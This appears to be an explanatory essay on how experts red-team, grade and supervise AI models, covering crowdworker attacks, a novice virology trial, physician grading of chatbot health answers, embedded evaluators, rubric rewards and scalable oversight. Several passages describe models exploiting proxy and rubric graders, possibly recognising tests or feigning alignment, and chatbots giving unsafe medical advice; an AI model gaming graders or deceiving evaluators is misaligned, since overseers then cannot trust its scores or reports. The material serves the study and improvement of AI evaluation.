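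Some crowdworkers were much better at provoking a model than others, and about 50 people made roughly 80% of the attempts. Workers were paid per conversation, and some reused one template with different words filled in. None of them tried to get the models to write harmful code, although Anthropic had trained the models partly on Python. Anthropic's own staff found successful kinds of attack that the crowdworkers had missed.

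Ganguli and colleagues tested models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. They report that models trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they grew, while the other kinds did not. But this trend comes from a reward model's harmlessness scores, which Anthropic had trained the RLHF models to do well on. The workers' own ratings show no clear trend with size. The larger models may have been safer, or they may just have been better at scoring well on the reward model.

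Anthropic also had three reviewers read each of 1,000 conversations and rate the attacker's success. When ratings of 3 and 4 are counted as success, the chance-corrected agreement (Fleiss's kappa) among the attacker and the reviewers was 0.49. If 35% of attempts succeed, a kappa of 0.49 means two people agree about 77% of the time, compared with 55% by chance. Agreement was slightly higher among the reviewers alone, with a kappa of 0.55. On the full five-point scale, kappa for the attacker and reviewers together was only 0.32.

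Most of this disagreement was probably about standards. The most common topics in the reviewed sample were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and unethical behaviour such as lying. People apply different standards to these topics, but any adult can understand the replies. Ganguli and colleagues were more worried about workers who asked how to build a bomb or make methamphetamine, because those workers might not know enough about weapons or chemistry to judge the replies. They suggested bringing in specialist organisations and letting workers flag replies that needed an expert.

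### Compliance and consequences

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia et al., 2026) distinguishes whether a model complied with a request from whether its output could cause harm. Red-teamers often mix up the two when they judge an attack. A layperson can tell whether the model complied in nearly any reply, but judging whether the output could cause harm may take years of training.

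Dangerous knowledge is especially hard to judge because a useless answer can look like a useful one. Instructions for making a weapon might have the right vocabulary, precise quantities and numbered steps, but contain a mistake that makes the procedure fail. A layperson would report them as a serious danger, which leads the developer to block harmless uses of its model. A layperson might also dismiss a short, vague reply that contains the one fact a trained chemist was missing, which leads the developer to release a model it should have held back.

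In a milder case from Anthropic's 2022 data, workers got models to produce what looked like people's private details. Ganguli and colleagues checked and found that some of the addresses were invented. They found other details, such as social security numbers, difficult to verify.

Wan and colleagues met the same limit when one of them labelled 1,040 replies to harmful requests. They note that someone with programming experience can tell whether code would work, but may accept a made-up claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. For requests about weapons or hacking, they counted a reply as a success if it gave steps, even steps that wouldn't work. This rule is sensible for testing whether a model refuses, and it allows a non-chemist to do the labelling, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the replies are.

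### When virologists score below the model

Hiring specialists solves this problem only as long as they know more than the model. The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025) compared virologists with AI models on practical problems from virology laboratories. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3, now long out of date, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists in their own areas.

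Suppose a virologist and a model with these scores answer the same question differently, and one of them is right. If their mistakes are unrelated, the model has the right answer about 73% of the time. A red-teamer who marks a model's laboratory advice as wrong because they disagree with it could therefore often be underestimating the model, which is more dangerous here than overestimating it.

A single expert's quick impression of a reply is no longer reliable enough to serve as a gold label, but virologists can still be useful graders. Recognising a good answer can be easier than producing one, and graders can look things up, ask colleagues or try a harmless version of a procedure. Experts also wrote the test and its answer key, so people with enough time could still settle these questions, although virologists may dispute some of the answers.

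A high score also doesn't mean that a model would help a criminal. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, point out that such tests cover factual knowledge and short tasks on a screen, but not manual skill or whether a beginner would know what to ask and how to use the reply.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues measured what people achieved with a model's help rather than estimating how dangerous its answers were. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together represent how a laboratory produces a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the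 internet. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers. Assessors who didn't know which group a participant was in checked the results against fixed criteria, such as the share of cells that were still alive.

Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. So few people finished that the data are compatible with anything from a three-quarters cut in the completion rate to a 2.6-fold increase. On growing cells, the easiest of the core tasks, 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People with the models also tended to get further, with a larger share of them reaching 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold increase in success, but the data were also compatible with a small decrease.

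The chat logs are some evidence of why an expert's reading of a conversation isn't enough. In the cloning task, models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Participants with access to the models placed their first order for materials sooner than the others, but ordered the right ones about equally often. A specialist reading the same chats might have spotted the errors, but would have had to guess whether a novice would spot them too.

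Participants' own impressions weren't reliable either. Over the study, participants who had access to the models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

A trial like this is very slow, and experts still have to choose the tasks and decide what counts as success. With 39 four-hour sessions per person, the design called for almost 24,000 hours of attendance, and the results came out six months after the last session. They are good evidence about the models of mid-2025 but weak evidence about those of late 2026.

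### Fifteen physicians and 888 answers

Most testing therefore still depends on specialists reading replies. For *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), Draelos, Afreen and colleagues typed 222 common health questions, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?", into four public chatbots. The questions came mostly from search-engine suggestions. Only judging the 888 answers took skill, and fifteen physicians did that without knowing which chatbot had written each one.

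They judged 21.6% of answers from Anthropic's Claude to be problematic, compared with 27.5% from Google's Gemini, 31.5% from OpenAI's GPT-4o and 43.2% from Meta's Llama. The share of unsafe answers, which could harm a patient who acted on them, ranged from 5% for Claude to 13.5% for GPT-4o.

A layperson would miss many of these dangers. GPT-4o suggested water or diluted juice to a parent who asked about a constipated child, but babies under six months shouldn't have water and can die from it. Another answer, about a child who had reportedly swallowed a penny, left out the question of whether the parent was certain it was a penny. A button battery looks similar and can kill. Neither reply contains anything obviously wrong, so the physician has to notice what is missing. The most common fault in the study was failing to ask a question that the advice depended on.

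To cover more questions, Draelos and colleagues had only one physician grade each answer. The same physician graded all four chatbots' answers to a given question, so the comparison between chatbots is reasonably fair. The absolute rates are less certain, because clinicians often disagree about such answers and a stricter group could have found much higher rates. The study also doesn't compare the chatbots' answers with physicians' answers to the same questions.

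The work also took a long time. The team collected the answers in late 2024, and the companies had updated their chatbots by the time the physicians finished. Draelos and colleagues call this an inherent limitation of manual red-teaming, since people can't quickly repeat the work for every update. The study's questions and comments will stay useful longer than its percentages, because a developer can ask a new model the same questions and check whether it still recommends water for babies.

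### What machines do now

Software can repeat a test on every version of a model, and researchers also use it for much of the judging. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 research papers on red-teaming. Of these, 51% used a classifier to decide whether a reply was harmful, 46% used an AI rater, and only 17% used human judgements (some used several methods). Just five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

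People still have to decide what counts as harm when software does the labelling. Wan and colleagues ran eight automated evaluators on the 1,040 labelled replies, which came from two models. For one model, the share of replies counted as harmful ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator. One evaluator rated the first model significantly safer than the second, while another leaned towards rating the second safer. The human labels showed little difference between the models. Some of the disagreement between evaluators came from errors, such as flagging refusals because they mentioned bombs.

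However, the evaluators all agreed on 928 of the replies. The 112 on which they split included 39 of the 48 that the human labeller had counted as harmful. At most three of the other nine were judged harmless by every evaluator, since the most sensitive evaluator missed only three. A person could therefore have found nearly all the harmful replies by reading about a tenth of the material. As with DeepMind's fact-checker, though, people would never see the errors that the software makes with confidence. The result also depends on one person's labels.

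Automated grading can also miss unsafe advice. Draelos and colleagues note that HealthBench penalises such advice only if a clinician has already listed it for that question, and there are countless ways to give bad advice. A physician reading the answer could notice a mistake that the experts who wrote the rubric didn't anticipate.

Developers' own test reports, called system cards, show that both people and software test the models. One that Anthropic published in early 2026 includes automated biology tests, two trials of how much the model helps people, expert red-teaming, and further red-teaming with CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models.

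Automation has also changed what an outside tester does. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran only a few tests of its own, over ten business days. For its staff, knowing which questions to ask and how far to trust the scores mattered more than knowing how to provoke a model.

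People still make the final judgement about dangerous capabilities, and the knowledge they need depends on the danger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached only the lower threshold. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion, partly because the model still had several weaknesses that limited its ability to stand in for such experts.

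A developer can test for the lower threshold with novices and harmless substitute tasks, as Hong and colleagues did. To test for the higher threshold, someone has to judge whether an unfamiliar idea would work, with no answer key and no way to check by building the weapon. The people best qualified to judge are the rare experts themselves, so few outsiders can check the developer's conclusion.

### Testers on the inside

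Some risks depend on knowledge that no outside specialist has, however skilled they are in biology or programming. For several years, OpenAI and other developers gave outside teams early versions of models to test before release. The teams testing GPT-5 looked at areas such as hacking, planning laboratory work and deceiving overseers. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models, tested GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, for strategic deception and sabotage.

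Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model is not enough. A model could cause serious harm inside the company long before its release, and the risk depends on the company's controls and procedures as well as on the model. Models may also recognise that they are being tested, so to bring out a behaviour in a realistic test, a tester has to know what the model's ordinary work looks like.

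Apollo Research offers such evaluations, so it benefits if developers accept this argument. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by researchers at the policy institute GovAI, makes much the same case. It recommends that independent evaluators work inside companies and cover at least the monitoring of AI agents, those agents' security controls and permissions, and the alignment of the models. To judge these, evaluators need to understand each company's software and how its staff use it.

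In October, Anthropic began giving a team from METR "employee-like access", which it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-person team works in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. Anthropic wants evaluators to be independent and to understand how tests can go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its trainers' aims. It also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, who stressed that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

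OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Their tasks are fairly specialised. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment. They will look at training, tests and use within the company, and examine whether the models' reasoning would reveal such attempts.

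Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has a six-week pilot starting in early December to assess how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce's staff can read models' unedited reasoning, a selection of internal tests and many transcripts from earlier runs. Because they are grading the tests as well as the model, they have to recognise behaviour that a test fails to bring out.

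What they can judge also depends on the access OpenAI gives them. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant further access, although Transluce can publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), AI safety researchers complain that the programme falls far short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

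Even good access may not settle the question. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2's research abilities from outside, with some information from Anthropic. It then used much more internal information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Outside testing can't measure this, because it depends on what staff do with the model. Much of the confidential evidence still had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so other specialists can't check METR's interpretation.

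## How far can a little expert feedback go?

In many fields, a few people can still judge a model's work well, but they can't judge enough of it. The fifteen physicians in Draelos and colleagues' study couldn't finish grading 888 answers before the chatbots changed. Training a model directly on an expert's scores can take around 100,000 scores.

Developers can get more from limited expert feedback in three ways. They can learn more from each judgement, choose more carefully which outputs the experts see, or have experts write rubrics for an AI rater to apply. In each case a model grades most of the outputs, so the result depends on how well that model follows the experts' standards.

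### Written comments instead of scores

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, had an expert write detailed comments on a small share of a model's outputs. A cheaper model, the proxy, used these comments to imitate the expert's grading, and its scores then served as the reward in training. Because the proxy only approximates the expert, training eventually produces outputs that it overrates. Ye and Benton dealt with this by repeatedly going back to the expert:

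1. Train the language model on the proxy's scores.
2. At intervals, have the expert score about 100 new outputs.
3. If the expert's scores have clearly fallen, stop and have the expert comment on outputs from the current model.
4. Update the proxy with the new comments and resume training.

The checks matter because Ye and Benton found it difficult to undo this kind of damage once it had happened.

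They tried the method on two tasks that have no answer key. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote stories of about 1,000 words, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI alignment research and planned the best first experiment. For comparison, they also trained each model directly on the expert's scores, which raised its average rating by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans. The table shows how much of that improvement each method recovered, and how many fewer expert judgements it used than direct training.

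| Method | Short stories (Qwen3-8B) | Experiment plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy that never sees the expert's comments | 8% | 39% |
| Comments used to rewrite the proxy's instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Comments used to retrain the proxy, small budget | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Comments used to retrain the proxy, large budget | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

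Rewriting the proxy's instructions, for example by adding a rubric based on the comments, helped with stories but not with plans. The rubric may have contained little that was new to Haiku 4.5. Retraining the proxy worked much better. In these runs, Ye and Benton updated the proxy at fixed intervals rather than waiting for the expert's scores to fall.

The expert's written comments were essential. When Ye and Benton trained a proxy for stories on the expert's scores alone, the language model began to exploit the proxy's mistakes within 200 training steps of every update, even though this proxy had as many expert judgements as the large-budget version. A proxy that learned from comments alone did as well as one that had both comments and scores. This makes sense, since a score of 62 doesn't show whether the plot or the prose was at fault.

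The expert also had to keep commenting as the model improved. A proxy given comments only on the untrained model's stories could not produce the full improvement in a new training run, but proxies given comments on later stories as well could. As a model improves, it makes different mistakes, and the expert has to see them before the proxy can learn to penalise them.

### The expert was a model

These experiments used Claude models in place of human experts, Claude Opus 4.1 for stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for experiment plans. This simplification was deliberate, because both models were much stronger than the ones being trained, as a human expert might be, and could grade 100,000 outputs for comparison.

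People would probably be harder to imitate. The three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study applied different standards, and a proxy that learned from all of them might not follow any of them well. Opus 4.1's scores for the same story typically varied by four or five points, but it was a single grader with fixed instructions. Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 also come from the same company, which may have made Opus's preferences unusually easy for the proxy to learn. And because Opus also measured the final improvement, the results show only that the trained models improved by Opus's standards, and a professional writer or researcher might not agree.

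The savings are also measured in judgements rather than hours. A model can write a detailed report almost as easily as a score, but a person needs more time for the report. If an expert takes 10 minutes to give a score and 40 to write a full report, a tenfold saving in judgements is only a 2.5-fold saving in time.

The reduced-feedback setup for Haiku 4.5 still used 3,000 graded plans before training began and 1,500 more at every update. At half an hour per plan, the first batch would take 1,500 hours, most of a working year. Much smaller batches may not work, because retraining the story proxy on too few comments at first made it agree with the expert less. Ye and Benton tested only two tasks and ran each method once or twice, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

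### Choosing what people compare

A reward model learns much more from some comparisons than from others. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of a prompt that asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The reward model learns almost nothing from a rater's choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", but it learns which answer is right from a choice between "positive" and "Neutral".

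To find informative pairs automatically, Asghari and colleagues added 100 small networks to the reward model that each estimate how good an answer is. For every prompt, the language model writes 16 answers, which make 120 pairs. Each small network predicts the probability that a rater would prefer one answer to the other, and the system shows the rater the pair on which these predictions vary most.

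Suppose all 100 networks give the first answer a 50% chance of winning. The outcome is uncertain, but every prediction implies that the choice is a matter of taste, and the variance of the predictions is zero. Now suppose half of the networks predict 90% and the other half 10%. The average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16, and a rater's choice would show which half is closer to the truth. The method therefore targets pairs that reveal gaps in what the reward model has learned, and the two answers in these pairs are often not equally good.

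Asghari and colleagues also changed when the model learns. In the older approach they compared against, raters judge answers from the original model before any of the training begins. In the new approach, the researchers update both the reward model and the language model after every 64 choices, so raters always compare answers from a recent version. Earlier attempts at this often collapsed partway through training. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive number to every reward.

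The new method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the older one with 200,000. Careful selection of pairs explains only part of this gain, because updating the models continuously helped a lot even when the system picked pairs at random.

The paper also gives a much larger estimate, a thousandfold reduction, in which one million choices with the new method would match one billion with the older one. This is an extrapolation from experiments with 200,000 training prompts and one choice for each. It extends the new method's curve to five times as many choices and the older method's to 5,000 times as many, so a small error in the shape of either curve could change the result greatly.

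As in Ye and Benton's experiments, a model stood in for people. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human feedback, made all the choices and decided which answers won in the final test. The tenfold saving therefore shows how quickly a small model can learn the preferences of a larger one. Real raters get tired and share blind spots, and a more efficient method would teach the model to exploit these weaknesses sooner.

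Ye and Benton tried picking the outputs on which the proxy's own scores varied most, and those on which it disagreed most with the expert, but neither method improved the proxy more than picking at random. They tested this only for rewriting the proxy's instructions, which could use just five to ten examples at a time. The benefit of selection may also depend on the type of feedback, because a choice between two nearly identical answers contains almost no information, while a detailed critique of any story probably contains some. A developer who collects simple comparisons therefore has more reason to select outputs carefully than one who collects written critiques. Selection has worked in testing, where Jain and colleagues sent people only the sentences on which an AI fact-checker was unsure.

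### Rubrics as a reward

An expert's time can go furthest when spent writing a rubric. Suppose a lawyer spends two hours writing a rubric for one task, and a model attempts the task 1,000 times during training. An AI rater can check every attempt against the rubric, whereas the lawyer would need 250 hours to grade them at 15 minutes each.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) was an early paper to use such scores to train models on tasks that can't be checked automatically. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes later work that used expert-written rubrics to train models to follow complex instructions. Models from 4 billion to 235 billion parameters also improved on tests they had not trained on. In another study the survey covers, combining rubrics for open-ended questions with automatic checks for questions with a fixed answer worked better than using either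 alone.

The AI rater usually decides separately whether an answer meets each criterion. As *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) sets out, the reward is then a weighted share of the available points:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_i$ is the criterion's weight, which is negative for things an answer should avoid. Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1.

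When a rubric adds up points, easy criteria can make up for a critical one. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives five points for advising the person to call an ambulance, and two each for explaining possible causes, asking about other symptoms, avoiding jargon and being friendly. An answer that does everything except mention the ambulance scores 8 out of 13. A blunt answer that only says, in plain words, to call an ambulance scores 7. Training on these scores would favour the more dangerous answer. One alternative in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is to group criteria so that an answer earns credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it.

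A model can also exploit an AI rater's mistakes, such as giving credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet. A stronger AI rater reduces this problem, but *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that it doesn't make up for what the rubric leaves out. Strong AI raters preferred the trained model to the original when they used the rubric, but preferred the original when they judged overall quality without it. The rubric rewarded covering many points more directly than it penalised long-windedness, drifting from the facts or irrelevant material.

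*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar pattern on tasks unlike those in training, where rubric scores rose at first and then fell as training went on. To counter this, it keeps the rubric as written but randomly leaves out some criteria each time the AI rater scores an answer. This makes it harder for a model to rely on a fixed set of easy points, but the rater still can't penalise an error that no criterion covers.

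### Errors that medical rubrics miss

The HealthBench rubrics are a good test of what expert-written criteria can catch, because physicians wrote them. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted errors in answers to questions from HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks. They defined 13 types of error, such as a wrong dose, an invented study or a missed drug interaction. A language model that had not seen the rubric inserted one error into each answer and left the rest unchanged. An AI rater then scored the original and altered answers.

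On all three benchmarks, the most common result was a tie. Farrow and colleagues calculated how often the original answer scored higher, counting a tie as half, so a rubric that didn't separate the versions would get 50%. HealthBench got 59.9%. HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question compared with HealthBench's eleven, was close to 50%. Switching to two other AI raters didn't change the overall pattern on HealthBench.

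Twelve clinical reviewers, including doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, examined a sample of 117 pairs. In 80.3% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change a diagnosis or how a patient's condition was managed. They largely agreed that wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds could have this effect, yet the rubrics were particularly bad at detecting both. In one example, a dose 100 times too high barely changed the score.

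Rubrics worked best when they included the specific fact the error changed. In a separate test, Farrow and colleagues started with rubrics that included the expected facts. When they removed the criteria that checked those facts, the share of ties on difficult errors rose from 3.6% to 39%. But experts can't list every possible mistake in advance, as Draelos and colleagues pointed out, and wrong numbers are especially hard to anticipate.

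Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. When they added each of the 13 error types to the rubric, the AI rater caught 90.6% of invented evidence and 61.8% of treatment errors, but it also marked real studies as invented, especially recent ones. They then had an AI system check individual claims against web searches in 380 pairs whose rubric scores had tied. It caught about 78% of the planted errors but also flagged claims as unsupported in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified those answers, so some of the flags may have been correct.

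The study measured scores but didn't train a model on them, and models may make different errors from the planted ones. Still, if a wrong dose doesn't lower the score, training on that score won't discourage it, and a better HealthBench score afterwards won't reveal the problem. One safeguard is to have experts read a random sample of high-scoring answers without the rubric and add criteria for the errors they find. This applies Ye and Benton's loop to rubrics, though when they revised a single rubric for all the stories, revisions after the first helped little.

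### Correcting an AI rater with expert labels

Developers also want to save expert time when they test a model. The simplest way is to let an AI rater grade everything, but its mistakes can distort the result. Suppose an AI rater answers multiple-choice questions itself and marks a model wrong whenever their answers differ. A better model will then lose a point for every question that it gets right and the AI rater gets wrong. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that on two-option questions this grading method can completely reverse a ranking of models, if every model gets right all the questions the AI rater does and some that it doesn't.

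A better approach is to have the AI rater grade many outputs and experts grade a few of the same ones. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends this instead of replacing the experts, and explains how to decide how many ratings of each kind to collect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also says some human labels are essential, and finds that corrected AI ratings can sometimes give a more precise result than human ratings alone.

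Suppose the AI rater approves 84% of 20,000 answers. On 500 other answers that experts have also graded, it approves 83% and the experts approve 89%. The AI rater is therefore about six points too strict, and the corrected estimate of the model's accuracy is 90%.

The correction itself is uncertain because it comes from only 500 answers. If the AI rater's verdicts closely follow the experts', the correction is precise and a few expert labels are enough. If they don't, grading another million answers with the AI rater won't help. Dorner and colleagues show that even the best method can reduce the number of expert labels by a factor of at most

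$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the experts' verdicts and the AI rater's.

### Why the saving is at most half

Their main result is that $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half when the AI rater is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. Correcting its bias then saves at most half of the expert labels. The proof requires the following conditions:

- The experts and the AI rater each judge an output as simply good or bad.
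- The outputs they judge are independent random samples from the same source.
- The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average whatever the AI rater's error rates are.
- The AI rater agrees with the experts on at least half of the outputs, but on no larger a share than the share of the model's outputs that are good.

Here, "no more accurate" means that the last condition holds. On questions with two options, the AI rater's agreement with the experts equals its own accuracy. On other tasks, the comparison is fair only if judging an answer is about as hard as producing one.

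If a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and an AI rater agrees with experts on 90 of the 100, the rater makes as many mistakes as there are wrong answers to find. In the best case, it catches all ten wrong answers but also rejects ten correct ones. Half the answers it rejects are therefore correct, which makes its rejections much less informative than the 90% agreement suggests. In this case $\rho^2$ is 0.44, and the developer needs 1.8 times fewer expert labels. If the rater instead misses five wrong answers and rejects five correct ones, $\rho^2$ is about 0.20, and the developer needs only about a fifth fewer labels.

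In the general case, let $b$ be the share of good outputs, so the variance of the experts' verdicts is $b(1-b)$. Among the outputs that get a particular verdict from the AI rater, let $r$ be the share that are good. The remaining variance of the experts' verdicts on those outputs is $r(1-r)$, which is at least half the smaller of $r$ and $1-r$.

Averaged over both AI verdicts, that smaller share is the error rate of the best guess anyone could make from the AI rater's verdict. Guessing "good" every time gives an error rate of $1-b$. Following the AI rater gives at least $1-b$, by the last condition. Always guessing "bad", or the opposite of what the AI rater chose, can't do better either, because at least half of the outputs are good and the AI rater agrees with the experts at least half of the time. The remaining variance is therefore at least $(1-b)/2$, and

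$$\frac{\text{remaining variance}}{\text{original variance}} \geq \frac{(1-b)/2}{b(1-b)} = \frac{1}{2b} \geq \frac{1}{2}$$

Experts must still resolve at least half of the uncertainty. The exact limit on the saving is a factor of $2b$, which approaches two only as the model approaches perfection.

In tests with models from 2024, the possible saving was usually well below twofold. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, it exceeded twofold only when leading models graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Letting the AI rater give a probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict helped a little. Dorner and colleagues prove that the same limit applies to probability ratings under the standard correction method, but they don't prove it for every unbiased method.

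The limit is looser if the AI rater is better than the model. An AI rater that makes a fifth as many mistakes as the model could in principle save up to 90% of the expert labels. This could happen where judging is much easier than doing the task, or where a developer has enough data to train a specialised AI rater. But for the most capable model in a field, there may be no better model to do the grading. The same limit applies to people who stand in for experts. If crowd workers' majority vote is less accurate than the model, correcting it with expert labels saves at most half of the expert labels that would otherwise be needed.

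### Expert hours for training and testing

Ye and Benton's tenfold saving is compatible with this limit because they saved labels in training, whereas Dorner and colleagues' result concerns measurement. A biased proxy can still be useful for training. If it scores every story 15 points too high, it still ranks them correctly, so training still favours the better stories, but an estimate of their quality would be 15 points too high. Ye and Benton also compared their method with having the expert score every output in training, which uses far more judgements than a good proxy needs. Dorner and colleagues' theorem compares the best correction with a random sample of expert labels, which is already quite efficient.

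Suppose an expert needs half an hour per output, and direct training would take 10,000 judgements. The developer also needs about 860 expert labels to measure whether a model is right 90% of the time, with a margin of error of two percentage points. The AI rater can reduce that number to about 480 at best, because it is no more accurate than the model.

| | Experts alone | With a proxy and an AI rater |
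|---|---|---|
| Training | 5,000 hours | 500 hours |
| Testing | 430 hours | 240 hours |
| Total | 5,430 hours | 740 hours |

Testing rises from 8% of the experts' time to about a third. Better training methods could reduce the 500 training hours further, but the 240 testing hours would remain unless the developer found a better AI rater or accepted a less precise result. The developer also has to repeat the test for every new model, because an AI rater that is six points too strict with one model may be too lenient with the next.

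How efficiently experts use their testing hours still depends on which outputs they label. The theorem assumes a simple random sample, but a developer can first sort the outputs by their AI score. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this on existing datasets of human judgements in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. They divided the outputs into ten groups with similar AI scores, sampled from each group in proportion to its size, and averaged the human labels. Adding the best simple correction based on the AI scores reduced the squared error by only another 1.00% to 5.27% in their main comparisons.

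More elaborate sampling plans sometimes made the estimate worse. Taking extra labels from the groups where the AI rater seemed unsure could do this, because people's judgements also varied in groups where it was confident. With proportional sampling, poor AI scores make the grouping less useful but don't bias the result, because only the human labels enter the average.

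## What can people contribute when no expert can check the answer?

Every method for making expert feedback go further assumes that the expert's labels are right. When a model outscores most virologists in their own specialities, as OpenAI's o3 did, an expert who marks one of its answers as wrong may be mistaken. People may still be able to supervise such a model, because checking an answer is often easier than producing one.

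### Checking versus producing

A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Computer scientists call the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly NP, and for many of these nobody knows a quick way to find a solution. If most work were this much easier to check than to do, a rater could supervise a model far more capable than they are.

But NP contains only problems whose answers are easy to check. For other problems, checking can be harder than producing an answer. Anybody can write a program that stops, such as one that prints "hello", but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. Checking is harder here because the checker has to handle any program, while the author can choose to write a simple one.

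Ordinary work has the same problem. A programmer who knows how attackers break into software can avoid risky techniques from the start, but a reviewer who receives 5,000 lines of somebody else's code has to rule out every security flaw, because an attacker needs only one. A reviewer who lacks the programmer's knowledge of security may not know what to look for. Similarly, when the chatbot suggested water for a constipated child, nothing in its answer looked wrong to a layperson.

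Many more answers to a hard question look good than are good, so a model may also learn to write wrong answers that pass the check, as happened in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

A good reply to both objections is that the checker doesn't have to accept an answer they can't check. Someone who can't tell whether a complicated program stops can send it back and ask for one that obviously does. Most proposals for scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising models on tasks that people can't reliably judge unaided, use some version of this approach to turn the answer into something a person can check. But people will sometimes reject a correct answer because nobody can make it simple enough.

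### Sandwiching

To find out whether such a method works, researchers need to know the right answers even though the people using the method don't. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed an experiment for this called sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people:

1. Choose a task on which the model knows more than the non-experts but less than the experts.
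2. Have the non-experts try to get reliable answers out of the model, using any method they like except help from experts.
3. Have the experts grade the result.

For example, people with no medical training might try to get GPT-3 to give sound medical advice without consulting a doctor or a textbook. Doctors would see the advice only at the end.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a simplified version run at Anthropic, with answer keys in place of experts. People answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a model that was often wrong. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of school and professional exams, and others were about a 5,000-word story that people had five minutes to consult.

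| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone (best method) | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model scored about ten points higher than people or the model alone. They asked it for individual facts before asking for an answer, asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, and restarted the conversation to check whether its answers were consistent.

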